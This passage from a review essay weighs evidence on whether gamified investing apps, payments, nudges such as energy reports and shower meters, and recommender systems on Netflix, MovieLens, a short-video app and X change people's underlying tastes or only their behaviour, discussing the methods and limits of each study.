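|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.6 | 47.5 | −2.1 |
| Confetti and praise | 57.3 | 58.1 | +0.8 |
| Private badges for the risky account | 52.6 | 54.0 | +1.4 |
| Public badges for the risky account | 52.5 | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| Private badges for the safe account | 51.5 | 47.4 | −4.1 |
| Public badges for the safe account | 53.9 | 51.1 | −2.8 |
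| Copy trading | 56.1 | 66.1 | +10.0 |

Broihanne concludes that people take more or less risk depending on which the badges reward. The evidence is better for badges that reward the risky account than for those that reward the safe one. The amount at risk fell by 2.1 points even with the plain version, so badges for the safe account lowered it by only about 2 points more when private and 0.7 points more when public. Confetti had no clear effect, and the students who saw it had been taking more risk before it appeared.

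Copy trading had by far the largest effect. After every four rounds, students learned who had earned the most and could copy that person's decisions for the next four. Only 15% to 26% did so at any one time, but those who did not copy took more risk too. Over four rounds, the top earner is likely to be someone who invested heavily in the risky asset and got lucky. Students already knew the asset's odds, so they learned nothing new about it from the top earner's luck. Some may have mistaken that luck for skill, and others may have wanted to catch up with the leader.

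The students didn't play again without the features, so the experiment can't show whether any of these effects lasted. After the game, they answered questions about their attitude to risk. Comparing those answers across the seven versions would have been an easy way to check whether preferences had shifted, but the paper uses them mainly to describe the sample and to study who copied.

### More risk with the same stated attitude

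Iannotta, Hartinger and Agasisti (2026), in *Pop-ups Pay Off*, compared behaviour with stated attitudes. They randomly assigned 704 undergraduates at an Italian university to three groups. Of these students, 488 completed the study. One group played a 20-round trading game for rewards that depended on their results. Another played the same game with short educational pop-up messages between investment decisions that warned about mistakes such as trading too often or following the crowd. A control group did not play.

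Students who saw the pop-ups put a larger share of their money into risky assets than those who played the ordinary game, but their stated attitudes to risk did not change. Iannotta and colleagues conclude that the students had become better at applying their financial knowledge and that their underlying preferences had stayed the same.

The other results support this interpretation. In the game, the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to volatility, was 51% higher for students who saw the pop-ups than for students who played without them. Two weeks later, the students who had seen the pop-ups also scored 15–16% higher than the control group on a financial knowledge test, about twice the gain from the game alone.

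Someone who learns to diversify can sensibly take more risk without wanting it more. Suppose the investor with the safe fund discovers four risky shares, each with the same odds as before, that rise and fall independently. If she splits her money equally among them, her average payoff is still £105, but she will rarely end up with as little as £40. Her expected utility is 10.11, compared with 10 from the fund. She therefore moves all her money from the fund into the shares, even though her utility function, $\sqrt{m}$, has not changed.

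Nearly a third of the students dropped out, although the main results held up in the researchers' checks for this. A questionnaire about risk may miss small changes in attitude, and the pop-ups taught lessons, unlike most commercial notifications. Still, this study is the best evidence in the group that people can take more risk in an app while their stated taste for risk stays the same.

### The people who choose these apps

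People choose their own investing apps, so heavier trading on game-like apps may partly reflect who picks them. In *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican used a randomised online experiment to separate this from the effect of the apps' features. Confetti, achievement badges and similar rewards raised trading volume by 5.17% on average, but people who preferred platforms with these features also already tended to trade more. The researchers attribute 70% of the difference in trading between game-like and plain platforms to who chose them and 30% to the features themselves.

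These percentages come from one experiment and may not apply to real brokers. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since the people most drawn to this kind of platform may also be the most affected by its features. According to Gathergood and colleagues, an earlier version of the study put the effect of the features at 12.5% among people who said they preferred such a platform.

Chapkovski and colleagues also found that notifications about price trends helped investors with accurate beliefs learn, but reinforced the mistakes of those with wrong beliefs. This is an effect on beliefs rather than on how much risk investors want.

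Surveys of app users have the same selection problem. For *The Role of Trading Apps in Shaping Investment Behavior* (2025), Freibauer, Rieger and Grawert surveyed 503 German adults in December 2022. Of these, 257 used trading apps, 114 had stopped using them and 132 planned to start. On a scale from 0 to 10, current users rated their willingness to take risks about one point higher than the general population and about 1.4 points higher than former users did.

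Apps would produce these gaps if they made people want more risk, but also if they attracted people who already liked risk. The gaps also depend on who stops using the apps. Half of the former users said they had lost money on an app, compared with 19% of current users, and the former users who had lost money were less willing to take risks. Suppose an app has ten users, five who rate themselves at 8 and five at 4, for an average of 6. If three of the cautious users lose money and leave, the average among the remaining seven rises to 6.9, even though none of them has changed.

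About 26% of current users said they now took more risk, while 12% said they took less. These answers describe behaviour, and people can't easily know what they would have done without the app. Freibauer and colleagues accept that their data can't separate the effect of the app from the kind of person who uses it.

### The same investors on a phone and on a computer

Kalda, Loos and colleagues (2021), in *Smart(Phone) Investing?*, used records from two German banks that show each customer's trades across devices between 2010 and 2017. More than 18,000 of these customers had traded on their phones. Even before they first used the app, they traded about twice as often as people who never used it, and stocks and stock funds made up a larger share of their purchases (68% compared with 58%).

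Kalda and colleagues compared purchases that the same investor made on a phone and on other devices in the same month. Phone purchases were 15.9 percentage points more likely to be a stock or stock fund. They were also 5.6 points more likely to be a "lottery-type" asset, which is cheap and volatile, with a small chance of a very large gain. Such assets made up about 12% of these customers' purchases overall. The gap between phone and computer was as large more than two years after someone started using the app as it was at the beginning.

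This is strong evidence that investors buy different assets on their phones than on their computers, though they may have chosen the phone when they already wanted to speculate. The gap itself can't be a change in preferences that carries over outside the app, because an investor whose taste for risk had changed everywhere would buy the same assets on both devices. The gap was also much larger after 5 p.m. than during market hours, which suggests that mood, tiredness or the setting plays a part.

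The better test is what people bought on their computers after they started trading by phone. Those purchases also became slightly riskier or more speculative on five of six measures. But investors choose when to install an app, and some might install it because they have just become interested in speculative shares.

One of the banks released its iPhone and Android apps at different times, which its customers could not control. Kalda and colleagues used these release dates to estimate the app's effect on purchases from other devices. The average effect was close to zero on five of the six measures. The exception was skewness, the tendency of an asset to offer a small chance of a large gain. Four of the measures did increase slightly some time after the release. A small effect remains possible, because many customers did not install the app straight away, which would dilute and delay any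 real effect.

The comparison based on release dates gives only weak support for the claim that investors also buy riskier assets on other platforms after they adopt smartphones. Some descriptions of this research are more confident. An earlier version of *Smart(Phone) Investing?* states that they do, and SAFE (2021), a financial research institute in Frankfurt, announced that the behaviour "carries over" to computers.

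Even a clear effect on computer purchases could have explanations other than a change in how much risk people want. An investor might buy a share on her computer because she had learned about it on her phone. She would also still be using the app, and any influence might fade if she stopped.

Broihanne describes an earlier experiment by Chapkovski and colleagues in which 605 participants used both a gamified and a plain trading platform. Those who started with the gamified platform reacted 3.5 times as strongly to the game features as those who started with the plain one. If the features had created a lasting taste for risk, people who used the gamified platform first should have kept taking more risk on the plain one, which would have narrowed the difference between the two platforms. But the order could have mattered for other reasons, such as practice or boredom.

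On present evidence, investing apps probably change the risks people take more than the risks they want. The experiments show that notifications, points and seeing other people succeed can change how people trade within minutes, and the bank records show that differences between phone and computer trading last for years. App users show higher risk tolerance in surveys, but this could be entirely because more risk-tolerant people choose the apps. No study here establishes a change in preferences that lasts outside the app. None randomly assigned people an investing app and then tested, months later and away from the app, how they chose between gambles with stated odds.

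## Do the effects last when the reward or nudge stops?

The investing experiments measured people's behaviour while the points and notifications were still on the screen. To find out whether the people themselves have changed, a researcher has to remove the reward or nudge and keep measuring. As with the loyalty points for cooking videos, an effect of price or presentation should then disappear, while a habit or new taste should remain.

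Other things can outlast it too, so a lasting effect still needs an explanation.

| What the reward or nudge changed | What should happen when it stops | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The price or the display | Behaviour returns at once | Look at the first few days |
| Attention | The effect fades as people forget | See whether a reminder restores it |
| Habit | The effect fades over weeks or months | Change the usual cue |
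| Beliefs | The effect lasts until people forget or learn otherwise | Ask what they expect from each option |
| Equipment | The effect lasts as long as the equipment | See whether it stays when the person leaves |
| Taste | The effect lasts and appears in other settings | Offer the same options elsewhere |

Changes to a phone's setup, like changes to equipment in a house, can make an effect last after the reward stops. Someone who deletes an app or turns off its notifications to earn a payment may never get round to reversing the change.

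Researchers need a comparison group to tell whether an effect lasts after a reward or nudge stops. For example, in *Alibaba's latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce*, KrASIA notes that daily use of the Chinese AI apps Qwen, Yuanbao and Doubao fell after a peak at Lunar New Year, and doubts that subsidies build lasting habits. That may be right, but people also go back to work after the holiday. Without similar users who got no subsidy, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the end of the subsidies and how much from the end of the holiday.

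### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested what happens when a reward stops, using a proper comparison group. From March to July 2020, they followed about 2,000 American adults whose phones logged their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants initially averaged 153 minutes a day. The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of them money to cut down for three weeks. Each hour off their daily average earned $50, up to a limit of $150, or $2.50 for every hour given up.

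During those three weeks, people offered the payment used the apps 56 minutes a day (39%) less than people who weren't. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. About two-thirds of the effect therefore disappeared soon after the payments stopped, as we would expect of a response to price, and the rest faded more slowly.

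To estimate habit from these figures, Allcott and colleagues use a habit stock like Becker and Murphy's. A share $\rho$ of the stock survives from one three-week period to the next, and each minute in the stock adds $\lambda$ minutes to current use. If $\tau_3$ is the effect in the paid period, and $\tau_4$ and $\tau_5$ are the effects in the two periods after it, then

$$\tau_4 = \lambda\rho\,\tau_3, \qquad \tau_5 = \lambda(\rho\,\tau_4 + \rho^2\tau_3)$$

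Dividing the second equation by the first and rearranging gives

$$\rho = \frac{\tau_5}{\tau_4} - \frac{\tau_4}{\tau_3} = \frac{12}{19} - \frac{19}{56} \approx 0.29$$

The unrounded data give 0.30, and $\lambda$ is 1.15, so in this model about 70% of the stock fades every three weeks. About half of the 12 minutes in the last period comes from what is left of the paid reduction, and the other half comes from lighter use in the three weeks before.

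The calculation has two equations and two unknowns, so it would fit almost any effect that fades, and the good fit is not evidence that habit was the cause. Allcott and colleagues leave the cause open. People may have learned something during the paid weeks and later forgotten it, or their online friendships may have lapsed for a while, leaving them less to look at. Changed phone settings could also have contributed. A permanent change of taste is harder to reconcile with an effect that shrank by nearly 80% in six weeks, though a small one could be part of what remained.

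Participants knew about the payment three weeks before it began. A far-sighted person of the kind Becker and Murphy describe would have started cutting down early, to make the paid weeks easier. The model predicts that such people would cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the payment began. In the second half of the waiting period, the actual reduction was about 2 minutes and could have been due to chance. Yet participants predicted the after-effects quite well when the researchers asked them to forecast their own use. They seem to have known that their present use would affect their later use, but to have ignored this while using their phones.

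### How much use comes from poor self-control?

The best-known figure from *Digital Addiction* is that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps. It comes from another part of the same experiment, in which randomly chosen participants could set daily time limits on their own apps, with no payment involved. They used the six apps for 22 fewer minutes a day over 12 weeks, and 78% still had limits tight enough to matter in the final three weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Allcott and colleagues infer that people were using the apps more than they would have chosen in advance.

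In the first three weeks the limits cut use by 24 minutes a day, or 16% of the starting average. The step from 16% to 31% depends on the habit model. If someone permanently uses her phone a minute less each day, her habit stock shrinks by $\rho/(1-\rho)$, which lowers her use by a further

$$\frac{\lambda\rho}{1-\rho} = \frac{1.15 \times 0.30}{0.70} \approx 0.49 \text{ minutes}$$

That reduction shrinks the stock again, and so on. Each original minute adds up to $1/(1-0.49)$, or about 2 minutes, so 24 minutes becomes about 48.

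The experiment did not show this doubling. If the limits had been weakening people's habits, their effect should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues note this conflict and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded faster than their habits did. That is possible, but the 31% is still an extrapolation, unlike the measured 16%. It is also unclear what the 16% means for total phone use, because about half the time the limits saved went to other apps on the same phone.

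The experiment recruited participants through ads on Facebook and Instagram and ran early in the pandemic, so the exact figures may not hold for other people or years. But the groups were chosen at random, so comparing them still gives good evidence that using these apps now leads people to use them more in the following weeks.

An app measured everyone's screen time automatically, but the researchers had fixed the payment rule in advance and it did not adapt to anyone.

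### What Alibaba's discounts left behind

The Chinese retailer Alibaba tried a reward closer to the ones in the earlier sections, a discount on products that people had put in their online shopping carts but not bought. *The long-term and spillover effects of price promotions on retailing platforms* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised experiment with more than 100 million customers and 11,000 retailers, in which only some customers got the discount. Olin Business School's *Olin study* (2019) dates the trial to between 12 March and 11 April 2016. The discounts doubled sales of those products on the day.

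The researchers kept tracking customers for a month after the discounts ended. Those who had received discounts viewed more products each day, added a larger share of them to their carts, were more likely to buy something, and paid slightly lower prices.

These after-effects were tiny. UCLA Anderson Review's *Online Coupons Work in the Moment* gives their sizes from a 2018 working version of the paper: 0.53% more products viewed, a 0.41% rise in the share that customers put in their carts, and prices 0.02% lower. Someone who would have looked at 1,000 products looked at about five more, and someone who would have paid £100 saved 2p. The summary gives the sample as 1 million users, so the final figures may differ a little. A sample this large lets researchers detect changes too small for customers to notice.

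The most natural explanation for the fuller carts is that customers had learned to leave products there and wait for a coupon. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation. Music listeners did something similar when they pressed "like" more often because they thought the algorithm was learning from it. The effects also appeared at sellers who had never offered a discount, so customers had not simply grown fond of particular shops. The cause of the extra browsing is less clear. It could be hope of another coupon, a habit of opening the app, or more enjoyment of shopping. Alibaba could have tested whether hope was the cause by telling a random half of the customers that the coupons had ended for good.

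Alibaba's platform automatically gave these discounts to randomly chosen eligible customers. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the results made the company more cautious about targeted promotions, because customers who learn to wait for coupons cost it money.

### When payment weakens a person's own motivation

The effects of payments often disappear once the payments stop. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2017), in *Do The Effects of Social Nudges Persist?*, collected ten field studies in which researchers temporarily paid people to exercise, study, lose weight, stop smoking or give to charity. Only four found behaviour consistent with a habit. More than a quarter of the original effect remained after a month in two of the ten studies, and any effect remained after six months in just one. This tally can understate how often effects last, because it counts every statistically insignificant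 after-effect as zero, and a small study can easily miss a modest effect.

Some psychologists expect people to do an activity less after a reward stops than if they had never been rewarded. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens, which the children already liked doing. One to two weeks later, with no certificate on offer, those children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no certificate. Children who had been given a certificate as a surprise drew as much as before.

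One common explanation is that a person who draws for a certificate concludes that she drew because of the certificate, which changes her beliefs about herself. The other is that a promised reward makes her feel controlled, which spoils the activity. If so, she might enjoy drawing less than before, and her ranking of drawing against other games would really have changed.

Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 such experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1999). The experiments usually measured how long people continued an activity when they were free to stop and had nothing more to gain. Rewards for taking part lowered this time by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. Praise raised it by 0.33. People's own ratings of how interesting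 they found the activity fell less, by 0.15 with rewards for taking part and 0.17 with rewards for finishing. Since behaviour changed more than stated interest, much of the effect may not be a change of taste.

In *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: The Myth Continues* (2001), Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce disputed the general conclusion. They separated tasks people found interesting from tasks they found dull. Rewards increased the time people later chose to spend on dull tasks, but did harm on interesting tasks when people expected a tangible reward that depended only loosely on how well they did. Both sides therefore accept that rewards can do harm under these conditions, and disagree mainly about how common the conditions are.

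Loyalty points for watching cooking videos would meet all of these conditions if the user already enjoyed the videos. She knows about the points in advance, they are worth something, and she earns them just by watching. When the points stop, she might watch less than she did before they began. Likes are closer to praise, which tended to increase motivation. The payment for using a phone less did not backfire, perhaps because few people enjoyed staying off their phones to begin with. Alibaba's discounts did not reduce later shopping either.

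Most of the classic experiments lasted minutes or hours, used puzzles or drawing, and had a person hand out the reward. People may mind less when software gives the reward, or mind more after a year of rewards.

### Energy reports that stopped coming

Nudges don't change prices, so their after-effects are easier to attribute to something other than money. The longest test of removing a nudge involves home energy reports, which are letters that compare a household's electricity use with its neighbours'. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied three American programmes with 234,000 households in total. After about two years, roughly a third of the households receiving the reports, chosen at random, stopped getting them.

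At first the letters worked like reminders. Households cut their electricity use within days of an early letter and then slid back. For households on quarterly letters, the effect of a single letter would have vanished in just over three months without another. After two years of letters, the effect was much more durable. Households had been saving about 3% of their electricity, and those whose letters stopped still saved about 2% on average over the next two to three years. Their savings shrank by only 10–20% a year. Households that kept getting letters saved 50–60% more than those whose letters had stopped.

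If the letters only taught people facts, the early sliding back is hard to explain, because people don't forget within a fortnight that an old fridge wastes electricity. The later persistence could come from habits, such as switching off lights, or from equipment. Allcott and Rogers checked the records of the utilities' own efficiency schemes, which subsidise things like insulation and new appliances. At one site, 48 in every 1,000 households with letters had joined a scheme, compared with 44 in every 1,000 without, a difference that accounted for less than 2% of the saving. At another site, households with letters were significantly more likely to join only one scheme, for energy-saving light bulbs, and it too accounted for very little of the saving. But the records would not include any bulbs or other small items that people bought outside the schemes.

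In *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, the revised version of the 2017 paper, Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect those purchases. When a resident moves out, her habits go with her, but the light bulbs and draught strips mostly stay. The letters also stop, and the next resident has never had one. Using nearly 140,000 homes whose first resident moved, the researchers compared homes that had received letters with homes that had not. Before the move, homes with letters used 2.1% less electricity. After new residents moved in, those homes still used 1.1% less, which means 52% of the saving remained.

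This is strong evidence that equipment matters, but its share of the effect is uncertain. The margin of error on the 1.1% runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%, so the building's share could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly four-fifths. Less of the saving stayed behind in rented homes, where tenants have less reason to install equipment, which also supports this explanation.

Brandon and colleagues attribute the other half of the saving to habit, but the evidence for this is weaker because they measured the full saving while letters were still arriving. Part of that half could be a short-lived response to the latest letter. Combining the two studies gives a rough check. In Allcott and Rogers's data, between 69% and 92% of the second-year effect remained, on average, in the period after the letters stopped. If equipment accounted for about 52 percentage points of that, 17 to 40 points would be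 left for habit, skill or a new concern about energy. This is only a guide, because the studies covered different households and periods. Neither study asked people whether they had come to care more about saving energy, so neither tested whether their tastes had changed.

Software produced the comparisons and chose tips to suit each household, but the reports arrived by post on a fixed schedule.

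### A shower meter that switches itself off

*How nudges create habits* (Byrne, Goette and colleagues, 2023) reports results that equipment cannot explain. The researchers sent 700 households in Melbourne a small meter that fits between the shower hose and the shower head, and 555 returned it with usable data. In one mode, the meter showed how much water the person had used and a picture of a melting ice cap. In the other, it showed only the water's temperature. The researchers programmed the meters to switch between modes after anywhere from 3 to 48 showers, and the meters recorded every shower in both modes.

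People initially used about 57 litres per shower. The display immediately cut this by 7.3 litres, or 13%, and the effect stayed the same while the display was on. When the display went off after 48 showers, people at first still used 7.7 litres less than they had initially. The saving then shrank by about 0.11 litres with each shower, and at that rate it would disappear after 70 showers. When the display went off after only 3 showers, about half of the saving disappeared immediately.

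The timing helps to separate habit from attention. In the habit-stock models, using less water today makes a person want less tomorrow, so the saving should have grown while the display was on, but it did not. Byrne and colleagues therefore propose a stock of attention instead. The display keeps people thinking about their water use, and they gradually stop when it goes off. Their attention model also predicted behaviour better than the habit model, including in data they had not used to fit it. Learning explains the results less well, because a person who had learned how much water she used would have no obvious reason to return to her old level.

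This complicates the removal test, because an effect can last for dozens of showers after a nudge stops without any change in what the person wants or in how habit affects her choices. Something similar may have happened in the phone experiment, where the effect of time limits did not grow as it should under a habit model. The people who had earned money for using their phones less may simply have kept monitoring their screen time for a few weeks.

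### Savings defaults over a working life

Many American employers put new staff into a retirement savings plan unless they opt out, and some also raise each person's savings rate every year by default. Early studies found large effects. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced such defaults between 2005 and 2011, comparing 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Projecting from the first year of employment, as the early studies did, would suggest that the defaults raised saving by 2.6% of income. When the researchers followed people for longer and counted withdrawals, the increase was 0.6% of income.

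The gap shrank partly because people without the default caught up by choosing higher savings rates themselves. Many people also declined the yearly increases. Across a larger group of 21 firms, only 43% accepted the first increase and 29% the third. Staff who left early often lost some of their employer's contributions, and people who left a job took out 42% of the money in cash.

No employer removed the default here, but leaving a job comes close to a removal test because the old employer's default stops applying and the worker has to decide what to do with the money. If years of automatic saving gave people a taste for saving, those who had been under the default should have withdrawn less than those who had not. Among people with similar balances, the two groups withdrew about the same. This is only weak evidence against a change of taste, since a default also enrolls people who care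 less about saving, and they might otherwise have withdrawn more. It does suggest that a default can hold someone's savings rate in place for years without making them keen to save. The "software" was a payroll rule that treated every new employee alike.

### How large are nudge effects to begin with?

Researchers disagree about the average effect of nudges even while they are running. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and estimated the average at 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied the same year, in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, that studies with positive results are more likely to be published, and that correcting for this lowers the average to 0.04, which may be no effect at all. Some nudges can still work with an average that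 low, and the energy reports and shower meters clearly did work in randomised trials. But the low average is a good reason to distrust small published studies of nudges that nobody has repeated. Brandon and colleagues cite another 2022 analysis, by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, which found that the measured effect was 0.7% smaller for each additional day that a study covered. That estimate is imprecise, and the studies that ran longer may have tested different nudges.

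### Nudges that return when attention fades

All these rewards and nudges followed preset rules. None came from a program that learned from each person's responses and adjusted, as a recommender or notification system does. The closest evidence on such a program comes from the schedules that Byrne and colleagues tested. Households that saw the water display for 48 out of 120 showers in one unbroken run saved an estimated 482 litres. Others that saw it for 48 showers in runs of 12, with gaps between them, saved an estimated 629 litres. The gaps did little to reduce the savings because the effect outlasted each run.

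Byrne and colleagues then used their model to work out the best schedule when feedback is scarce. The display should stay on at first to build up attention, then go off until attention drops to a lower limit, and come back on until attention has recovered. A notification program could learn a similar schedule for each user by trial and error, sending a message whenever she begins to lose interest.

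The user's log would then show months of steady behaviour, just as it would if she had acquired a taste. To find out whether she had, the operator would have to stop the messages for longer than her attention lasts without them. In the shower experiment, that would have meant waiting about 70 more showers after the 48 with the display.

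## Do recommender systems change tastes and opinions?

The energy letters and shower meters followed fixed rules, so when an effect lasted, researchers could look for its cause in the household. A recommender keeps learning from its users. If a viewer still watches extra cookery shows a month after a promotion ends, her tastes may have changed, or the software may have learned to show her more of them.

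### Ratings that follow ratings

Many sites display a prediction of how much a user will like something. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) tested whether such predictions affect how much people later say they liked it. In two laboratory experiments, people saw a recommender's rating of a television programme, watched the programme and rated it straight afterwards. Their ratings moved towards the recommender's. In a third experiment, the shift grew in proportion to the change in the displayed rating.

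The recommender's influence also depended on how reliable people thought it was. This differs from the effect of a social security number on what people will pay, because a trusted prediction gives some reason to revise a judgement. A viewer who can't decide between three stars and four may sensibly choose four because the site predicted it. The result supports the view that people partly construct their preferences when someone asks for them. It is weaker evidence of a lasting change in taste, since people rated only the programme they had watched minutes earlier.

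ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of later experiments by the same group, reports that displayed recommendations influence what people are willing to pay as well as their star ratings.

Anchored ratings also contaminate the system's inputs, according to *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*. Suppose a user would have given a film three stars, but the site predicts five and she gives it four. The prediction was off by two stars, but the logged error is only one. The site then recommends more films of that kind, and its record of her tastes grows less accurate.

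### What film recommendations change

Before watching a film, a person has only an expectation of how good it will be. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports the MovieLens field experiment that found effects on these expectations. The researchers followed more than 1,000 MovieLens members for six months. For each member, they randomly divided the 750 films that the site's algorithm ranked highest into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It asked members what they expected of films in the second group, without recommending them. It did neither with films in the third group, which served as a control.

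Asking a member about a film makes her think about it without telling her that the site expects her to like it, so the comparison separates the effect of noticing a film from the effect of the recommendation. Members watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the films they were only asked about and 3.0% of the films in the recommendation group. Most of the increase therefore didn't come from being reminded that the film existed.

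Much of the effect probably came from information. When members were very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. Recommendations also made members 4.5 percentage points more likely to open a film's details page, from a base of 1.2%. The measured effect on beliefs may be too small, because the researchers could ask again only about films that a member hadn't yet watched. That comparison often left out the members whom a recommendation had persuaded most.

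Watching a film also changed what members expected of similar films, so one recommendation could affect later choices. Aridor and colleagues did not test whether enjoyment itself changed. MovieLens is noncommercial and doesn't host the films, so it has less reason than most sites to mislead people.

### What Netflix can identify

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, studied a commercial site with a much more prominent recommender. They modelled the choices of two million American Netflix users among about 7,000 titles. In simplified form, the utility of title $j$ for user $i$ on day $t$ is

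$$u_{ijt} = v_{ijt} + b\,R_{ijt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $v$ is the user's underlying preference, which the model infers from her viewing history, $R$ is 1 if Netflix recommends the title and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else. The bonus $b$ combines two effects of a recommendation, getting the user to consider the title and giving her information about it. It applies only while Netflix recommends the title.

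The researchers checked the model against a randomised experiment. Netflix varied the share of recommendations from different categories across users, and the researchers measured which titles people turned to instead. The model's predictions of these switches had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. This is good evidence that prominence on the homepage affects what people watch and that the model captures this effect.

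The researchers also used the model to estimate how much of this is a mechanical effect of display. They compared a user who gets a Netflix recommendation for a title with an average user who doesn't. They attributed 51.3% of the gap in viewing to the first user already being more interested in the title, 6.8% to the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9% to its extra effect on the people Netflix picks.

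Suppose an average user has a 0.1% chance of watching some title on a given day, and a recommendation would triple it to 0.3%. If that increase of 0.2 points is 6.8% of the gap between an average user without the recommendation and a user Netflix picks to receive it, the whole gap is about 2.9 points. The user Netflix picks would then have a 1.6% chance of watching without the recommendation, because she already liked that sort of title, and nearly double that, 3.0%, with it.

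None of this requires her taste to change. $v$ does move as her history grows, but the researchers wanted to predict that movement and did not try to determine whether watching a crime drama makes her like crime dramas more or only reveals that she liked them already. The researchers, most of whom worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, make no precise claims about how much users gain.

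### A changed user or a changed algorithm

The algorithm can also cause a lasting change in viewing. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a campaign to encourage people to go to bed on one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the app gave these videos a higher ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

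During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the algorithm learned from the reminders. Before the campaign, it seldom showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it lacked data on their interest. The reminders provided that data. The algorithm then gave those people a feed they liked better, and they stayed up watching it.

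A recommender system can change how much someone watches without changing her tastes. Suppose an app shows someone 40 cooking videos a day and she watches a quarter of them, or 10. If the app starts showing her 80 and she still watches a quarter, she watches 20. If it keeps showing her 40 but she starts watching half, she also watches 20. She watches twice as many videos in both cases, but only the second gives any reason to think her tastes have changed.

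The app's logs record both what the algorithm showed users and how much of it they watched. After the campaign, the algorithm showed treated users more videos in categories related to celebrity entertainment, such as games and anime, and fewer in categories such as cars and books. Users also watched a larger share of what it showed them in almost every category. Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had become better at picking videos within each category. They acknowledge that users might instead have grown fonder of the app, but then live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking did not cover, should also have gained viewers, and they did not.

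The explanation is plausible, but some details fit it poorly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity videos in the feed rose by only 0.6% of its usual level, compared with 3.9% for games. The researchers also expected the algorithm to learn most about people to whom it had previously shown a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates lean that way, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The app also picks videos partly by time of day, so if it shows more games at night, people who had simply got into the habit of staying up later would see more games.

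The effect of a single reminder is also easy to exaggerate. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign. But that percentage is their extra viewing divided by the average for all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night that week. The rise must have been smaller relative to the reminded users' own usual viewing.

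Stopping a nudge and waiting is a poor test of changed tastes when a recommender has learned from the nudge, as the campaign shows. The app could have run a better test by deleting what the algorithm had learned during the campaign about a random half of the treated users. Any resulting drop in their extra viewing would have been the algorithm's share, with the rest coming from the users themselves.

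### Three experiments on political opinions

Political opinions combine beliefs and values. Someone may come to support a higher minimum wage because she now expects it to cost few jobs, which is a change in $P$, or because she has come to care more about low earners, which is a change in $U$. Experiments on recommenders rarely separate the two kinds of change. But they have an advantage over viewing data because researchers can ask about opinions in a survey, where the recommender doesn't control the options.

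Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and controlled its recommendations (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered people's own feeds on X, formerly Twitter (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use X with its algorithm on or off (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*).

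| Experiment | What changed | People | Length | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of YouTube | Political slant of recommendations | 8,883 in four experiments | About 23 minutes | Mostly undetectable |
| Reordered X feed | Number of hostile political posts | 1,256 | 7 days | About 2 degrees of warmth on a 100-degree scale |
| X algorithm switched on | Chronological feed to algorithmic feed | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
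| X algorithm switched off | Algorithmic feed to chronological feed | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

In the first three YouTube experiments, people answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later, they watched a video on the subject and chose up to four more, each time from four real YouTube recommendations. The slanted system recommended three videos that took the same side as the one they had just watched, and the balanced system recommended two. Afterwards, they answered the questions again.

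The slanted system made the videos liberals chose more liberal by 6 percentage points and the videos conservatives chose more conservative by 12, but it hardly changed people's opinions. On a scale from 0 for the most liberal answers to 1 for the most conservative, Liu and colleagues could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04. They found only two shifts, both small and both in the third experiment: 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative.

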